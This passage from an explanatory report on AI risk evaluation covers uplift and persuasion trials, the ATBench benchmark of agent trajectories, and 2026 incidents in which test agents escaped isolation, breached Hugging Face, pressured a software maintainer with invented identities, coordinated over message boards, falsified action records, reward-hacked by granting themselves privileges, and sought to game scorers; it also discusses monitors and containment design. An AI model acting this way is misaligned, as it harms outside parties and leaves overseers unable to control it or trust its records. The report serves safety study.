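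False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. A grader who marked the transcripts for accuracy would therefore have given low marks to messages that persuaded people. In this case, testing without people makes the system look less dangerous than it is.

The persuasive effect had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Participants were also paid, whereas a real campaign would first have to get strangers to chat for 15 minutes.

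These experiments compare conversations with other conversations, so they don't show how much the back-and-forth adds to the text. To find out, researchers would have to give another group the same claims in a fixed message. If the number of claims matters most, a long leaflet might work nearly as well, as long as people read all of it.

### Bottleneck or channel

Whether a test with people raises or lowers the estimate of danger depends on what the person has to do between the model's output and the harm. In laboratory work, the person has to ask the model for help, understand the answer and carry out the procedure. She can fail at each stage, so her results fall short of what the model's exam score suggests. In persuasion, the person only has to read and be convinced, and his replies help the model choose its next message.

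Some crimes depend on both what the criminal can do and how the victim responds. In phishing, the request to the model may contain nothing suspicious, but the criminal still has to build the fake page and collect the money, and the victim has to believe the email. A test that recruited people only to play the criminal would measure how much the difficulty of the criminal's tasks limits the harm, but not whether the email deceives victims.

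The bottleneck also limits some users more than others. In its September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who know how to challenge the model catch its errors more often, while others carry them forward. In one exercise on protecting a crop from disease, teams paired biologists with people skilled in using language models. Graders couldn't reliably distinguish the general biologists' plans from those of plant disease specialists.

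A trial with undergraduates is poor evidence about what trained scientists could do, because scientists can use a model's suggestions in ways that novices cannot. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 made a DNA cloning method 79 times more efficient over several rounds of laboratory experiments. In the trial, the novices had struggled with wrong sequences when cloning. The people who misuse these systems are not always novices. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Anthropic has stopped several scientists who were using its models to work on potential biological weapons.

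### Two readings of a null result

The laboratory trial can be read as reassuring. The novices had a stocked laboratory, 156 hours, unlimited attempts and models without safety classifiers, yet nearly all of them failed to complete the central tasks. Someone working in secret would also have to find the equipment and materials. The interval is wide, but it still makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled novices' success on a typical task.

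The result can also be read as a lower bound that better models or better users will exceed. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The novices in the computer-based study often scored below the models they were using, so people could gain a lot from practice even if the models don't improve. By June 2026, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

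"Lower bound" is a loose description, because the interval includes values below 1 and so the trial didn't establish any uplift. The argument for it is that models and users will improve. That is reasonable to expect of models but less certain for users, because the novices who used the models most did no better. The two readings are still compatible, because the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but weak evidence about anyone using a later model.

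A developer claiming that its model gives no material uplift should say beforehand how much would be material, then show that the whole interval lies below that figure. Anthropic's limit for the written plans of 2025 was a ratio of 2.8, according to *Claude 4*. The laboratory trial's upper end of 2.62 is just below that limit but above a limit of 2. When groups are small, a chance difference in scores can change whether a result passes. If the control group in the Opus 4 trial had scored 22% instead of 25%, well within the margin of error, the ratio would have been 2.86 instead of 2.53, which is over the limit.

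Larger trials would help, but they would be expensive. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. In total, that is about four times as many novices as Hong and colleagues recruited, and each would spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

Even a clear result would not be a direct measure of risk, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

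## What changes when the system can act in a live environment?

In the laboratory trial, people had to carry out the models' suggestions, and most couldn't. An agent carries out its own suggestions, so it isn't limited by what the user can do.

An agent works in a loop. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action such as a search or a purchase, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes or somebody stops it. The software around the model adds each action and result to the text that the model reads before the next step. By the fiftieth step, most of the agent's input may be a record of its earlier steps, which no tester can write in advance.

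The agent can also change its setting, *c*, which the expression for expected harm treats as fixed. For example, an agent that finds a password in a file can take actions that were not available before. The setting at the next step, *c*ₜ₊₁, therefore depends on the current setting, *c*ₜ, and the agent's action, *y*ₜ. A tester who lists everything a system can do at the start of a task may miss abilities it gains along the way.

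### A harmful sequence of permitted steps

Suppose the recipe app can read a user's calendar, so that it doesn't plan dinners for evenings out, and can post meal plans to a public neighbourhood group where people swap spare ingredients. The user asks it to plan August's meals and share the plan with the group. The calendar shows that the family will be abroad from the 3rd to the 17th, so the app leaves those evenings blank. It then posts the plan with the address where neighbours can collect ingredients, and any burglar in the group can tell when the house will be empty.

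The user allowed every step, and nothing in the plan is false or offensive. A filter that examined each action alone would let them all through. To prevent the harm, a rule would have to connect two steps by keeping what the app reads in the calendar out of its public posts.

A developer cannot check every sequence of actions. With 20 permitted actions, there are 3.2 million possible five-step sequences (20⁵), not counting differences in what the app writes at each step. Testers therefore have to sample trajectories and judge each one as a whole.

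### Judging a finished trajectory

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models and safety filters can tell safe agent behavior from unsafe. The benchmark, released in April, contains 1,000 records of agents at work, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. The records average nine turns each and together use 1,954 different tools. A language model wrote them, including the tools' replies, and five reviewers then checked them all. The scores therefore measure how well the models and filters judge these records, not how often real agents misbehave.

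In one unsafe record, a hidden instruction leads an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to a chat server. Li and colleagues also wrote safe versions of unsafe scenarios by removing the danger or having the agent handle it properly. In some longer records, the agent receives a permission or a piece of information early on and misuses it only several turns later.

Each unsafe record has three labels: where the risk entered, what the agent did wrong, and what harm followed. The sources of risk fall into four families: the user's input, what the agent observes in its environment, external tools, and faults in the model's reasoning. When several sources seem possible, annotators choose the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe. In the cashew example, that would be the wrong tag on the website. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single label can miss other valid explanations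 when a harm has several causes. But people can apply the rule fairly consistently, since three independent annotators agreed with the official source label 84.7% of the time on a sample of 50 records.

The models found this much harder:

| Judge | Unsafe trajectories caught | Safe trajectories wrongly flagged | Source of risk named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 40% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 18% | 18.4% |
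| Qwen3.5-397B, an open model | 70.2% | 37% | 7.7% |
| AgentDoG, a small model trained to judge trajectories | 88.9% | 61% | 46.8% |

*(The third column is calculated from the published precision and recall.)*

Li and colleagues rank the judges by F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe trajectories caught with the share of unsafe verdicts that are correct. GPT-5.4 came first with 76.7%. Qwen scored 67.8%, only 1.4 points more than a judge would get by calling every trajectory unsafe.

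False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where few trajectories are harmful. If 10 in 10,000 trajectories were harmful, a monitor with GPT-5.4's error rates would catch about nine of them and also flag about 3,950 harmless ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because many of ATBench's safe trajectories contain an attack that the agent resisted, and ordinary work is easier to recognise as harmless.

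The judges identified the source of the danger most reliably when it was the user. GPT-5.4 identified it correctly in 73.8% of the trajectories with a malicious user, but in almost none of those where a tool secretly did something harmful. In one case, all the judges detected the danger, but most attributed it to a more familiar source, such as the user or unreliable information. A company that relied on such a judge to decide what to fix might tighten its rules for users and leave the harmful tool connected.

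Some filters built for chatbots missed most of the unsafe trajectories. Of the 497, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 30.9% and Qwen3-Guard caught two, or 0.4%. The standard instructions for both filters limit them to judging the last message. ShieldAgent, whose instructions cover an agent's actions and tools, caught 81.4%. The difference in instructions could plausibly explain the gap, but Li and colleagues did not test this by changing the instructions, and the filters were also built to detect different dangers.

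### Three sets of incidents in 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing seven models on simulated computer networks used for practising cyberattacks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

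Someone reading the agent's outputs one at a time could have caught the malicious code, as the maintainer did. The supporting messages would have been harder to catch, because a note asking a maintainer to approve a change can look as ordinary as the phishing email about an urgent deadline. Only someone who knows that the same agent wrote the code and invented the person asking for approval can see the deception.

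The setting contributed a good deal to the agents' behavior. They had an open internet connection, and in a number of runs a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it had no monitor designed to watch the runs as they happened. But the faulty instructions can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

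In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Single outputs can be particularly uninformative when a test is misconfigured, because the same command can reach a practice network or a real company depending only on the connection.

The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

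METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score the test. ("Wanted" and "believed" here describe the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.) They had already found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But after reading the paper behind ExploitGym, they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers days earlier and passed.

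A test that checked only final answers would therefore have given a cheating agent full marks. It would have missed the break-in and credited the agent with an ability it had not shown.

The tasks were part of the problem. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that were allowed more reasoning also tended to join these discussions more often.

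After the incident, OpenAI tested what would have happened with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public products, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a company that runs many agents. Suppose the chance of serious trouble falls from 1 in 100 runs to 1 in 10,000. Across 20,000 independent runs, there is still about an 86% chance that at least one causes serious trouble. One run can also affect others, as in the actual incident, where a single agent set up the message board that the others then found.

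Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff also missed chances to stop it by failing to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

### Watching a long task

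OpenAI already had a system for monitoring agents during long tasks, but it was not running on these tests. The system uses *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which another model reads the reasoning an agent writes before acting. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

A second safeguard, which OpenAI calls auto-review, checks actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. In OpenAI's tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. Many of these actions, unlike the recipe app's steps, looked dangerous on their own, so a check on single actions could have stopped them if someone had switched it on. Judging whole trajectories matters most when the individual steps look harmless.

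These results may be somewhat optimistic because OpenAI improved the monitoring it used in its investigation after learning what the agents had done. A monitor tuned to one incident may do worse on a different one.

The agents' reasoning was useful to read because it was often frank. METR found agents acknowledging that the attack was outside their assigned task before they joined in. The record of their actions was less reliable. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record so that it showed one command while a different one ran. All the examples METR noticed were small trials, but it warns that more sophisticated falsification would have been harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts may concern different records, but judging an agent by its trajectory requires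 a record that the agent cannot edit.

The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so the models may not have learned to treat it as visible to a scorer. If so, a developer that starts rewarding and penalising agents' reasoning could lose one of its best sources of evidence.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff could keep following this rule only if false alarms were much rarer than they were with the judges in ATBench.

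### Agents that influence each other

One agent's output can become another's input. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A test of the first agent alone might have recorded its hesitation as good behaviour. The "GO" message worked much like a prompt injection, although it came from an agent in the same set of tests.

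Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop others from spreading private data.

Working together also increased what the agents could do. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents near the end of their allowance ran experiments that could ruin their own results, so that others could learn from the outcome. But the agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. Testing one agent at a time would have measured neither the extra ability nor the effect of other agents' messages.

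### When a test can cause the harm

None of these runs served a customer, but they exposed the maintainer and Hugging Face to the agents. In that sense, an agent that can reach the internet is already deployed, even if its operators call the run a test.

In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) distinguishes the terms "evaluation" and "deployment" for reasons that imply an evaluation can be the riskier of the two. Evaluators may switch off safeguards to see what the safeguards would normally suppress, and they do this before anyone knows what the system can do.

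Lu also compares AI evaluation with ordinary software testing. When a program fails a test, a programmer changes it and runs the test again, whereas an agent that fails can make a new plan, look for another tool or ask another agent for help, all within one run. Because evaluators usually specify the goal and leave the method open, repeated attempts push the agent towards any route that works, which may include a route out of the test if the intended one is closed.

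Evaluators could prevent this by sealing the environment, but they would learn less. AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and agents needed it to download tools. In a sealed network, the agents could not have contacted a real maintainer, and AISI might not have discovered that they would try. But the maintainer, unlike the volunteers in NIST's field tests, had not agreed to take part in an experiment. AISI says it will now require a specific reason for internet access and build finer controls over what agents can reach.

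As a compromise, Lu proposes putting one boundary inside another. Evaluators can relax safeguards within the inner boundary, while the outer one always protects the real world. If an agent breaks through the inner boundary, evaluators can let it continue to see what it does, and stop it if it threatens the outer one. For the recipe app, they could build a replica supermarket that accepts orders but has no connection to a real shop or bank.

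The outer controls can be simpler than the agent they contain. A rule that blocks the public internet can be enforced without working out what the agent is planning. Lu acknowledges that some safety conditions are harder to check, since deciding whether a message is deceptive, for example, takes judgement. For those cases she suggests several supervisors that use different methods or sources of evidence. This takes time and computing power, and it still fails if all the supervisors rely on the same wrong information.

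Stopping an agent also takes some care, because it may have passed work to another agent or scheduled something for later. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Switching off the agent would start the task, so evaluators have to disable the program first. If an agent has already changed another organisation's system, shutting down the agent may not undo the damage.

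Lu presents a design without testing it, so readers can't tell from the article how well it would hold. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before the incident, and the agents still got out through unknown flaws. This supports using several independent barriers, but it also gives reason to doubt that any one of them should be called an "outer boundary".

### Agents that recognise a test

Even a safe and realistic test can mislead evaluators if the agent recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs in ordinary use, but in only 0.1% of the runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises eight tests in ten, the evaluators will measure a rate of 0.28%, less than a third of the rate in ordinary use.

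A test can also exaggerate the danger, because an agent that thinks a practice network is a game might do things there that it would not do to a real company. AISI doesn't yet know how far this explains its own incident. Its analysis found mixed evidence about when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world and how far it believed the scenario was fictional.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents knew they were being tested, since they spent days trying to figure out how the scoring worked. But at least some of them did not think Hugging Face was part of the test. OpenAI quotes one agent reasoning that the attack was on an outside company and arguably unauthorised, and that the goal was still to find the solution. A mistaken belief that the victim was imaginary cannot explain the behaviour of agents like that one.

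Lu recommends monitoring that doesn't send its findings to the agent or store them where the agent can read them. This may keep the agent from noticing the monitor, but an isolated network with no working websites, and with invented colleagues who answer instantly, is still easy to recognise as a test. Containment measures can therefore make a dangerous agent's behaviour less typical.

### A fault in the model?

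The incidents can also be read as evidence about the models. On this reading, the models already had a disposition to break rules in pursuit of a goal, and the environment merely revealed it. AISI's runs give this some support, because models in broadly the same conditions behaved differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
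| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares differ more than we would expect if only the setting mattered. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Faulty instructions also affected only some of the runs. Zero in 44 runs, spread over five models, is weak evidence that those models are safe. Even if the runs had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6%.

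OpenAI's account of its training is better evidence for a disposition. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their task during one training run for the internal model, and that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. Some training tasks were broken, and the model earned rewards for getting round the faults. In one, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface did not allow this. The agent gave itself extra privileges, changed the time and received the reward. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the technical findings, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

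The tendency existed before the July tests began, so weak containment alone does not explain the breach. But the test environment did more than reveal the tendency, which could become a hundred times weaker under the product's instructions and software. The tendency also came partly from an earlier environment, the broken training tasks. An agent that tends to keep searching whenever it is stuck may do no harm if it can finish its task, but it becomes dangerous if the task is impossible and other agents are sharing ways around the controls.

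If good instructions only suppress a fault in the model, the fault may return when a customer writes different ones, which is a good reason to change the model as well as the setting. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. Evaluators could test this training by giving agents an impossible task in a sealed environment, first with the product's instructions and then without them.
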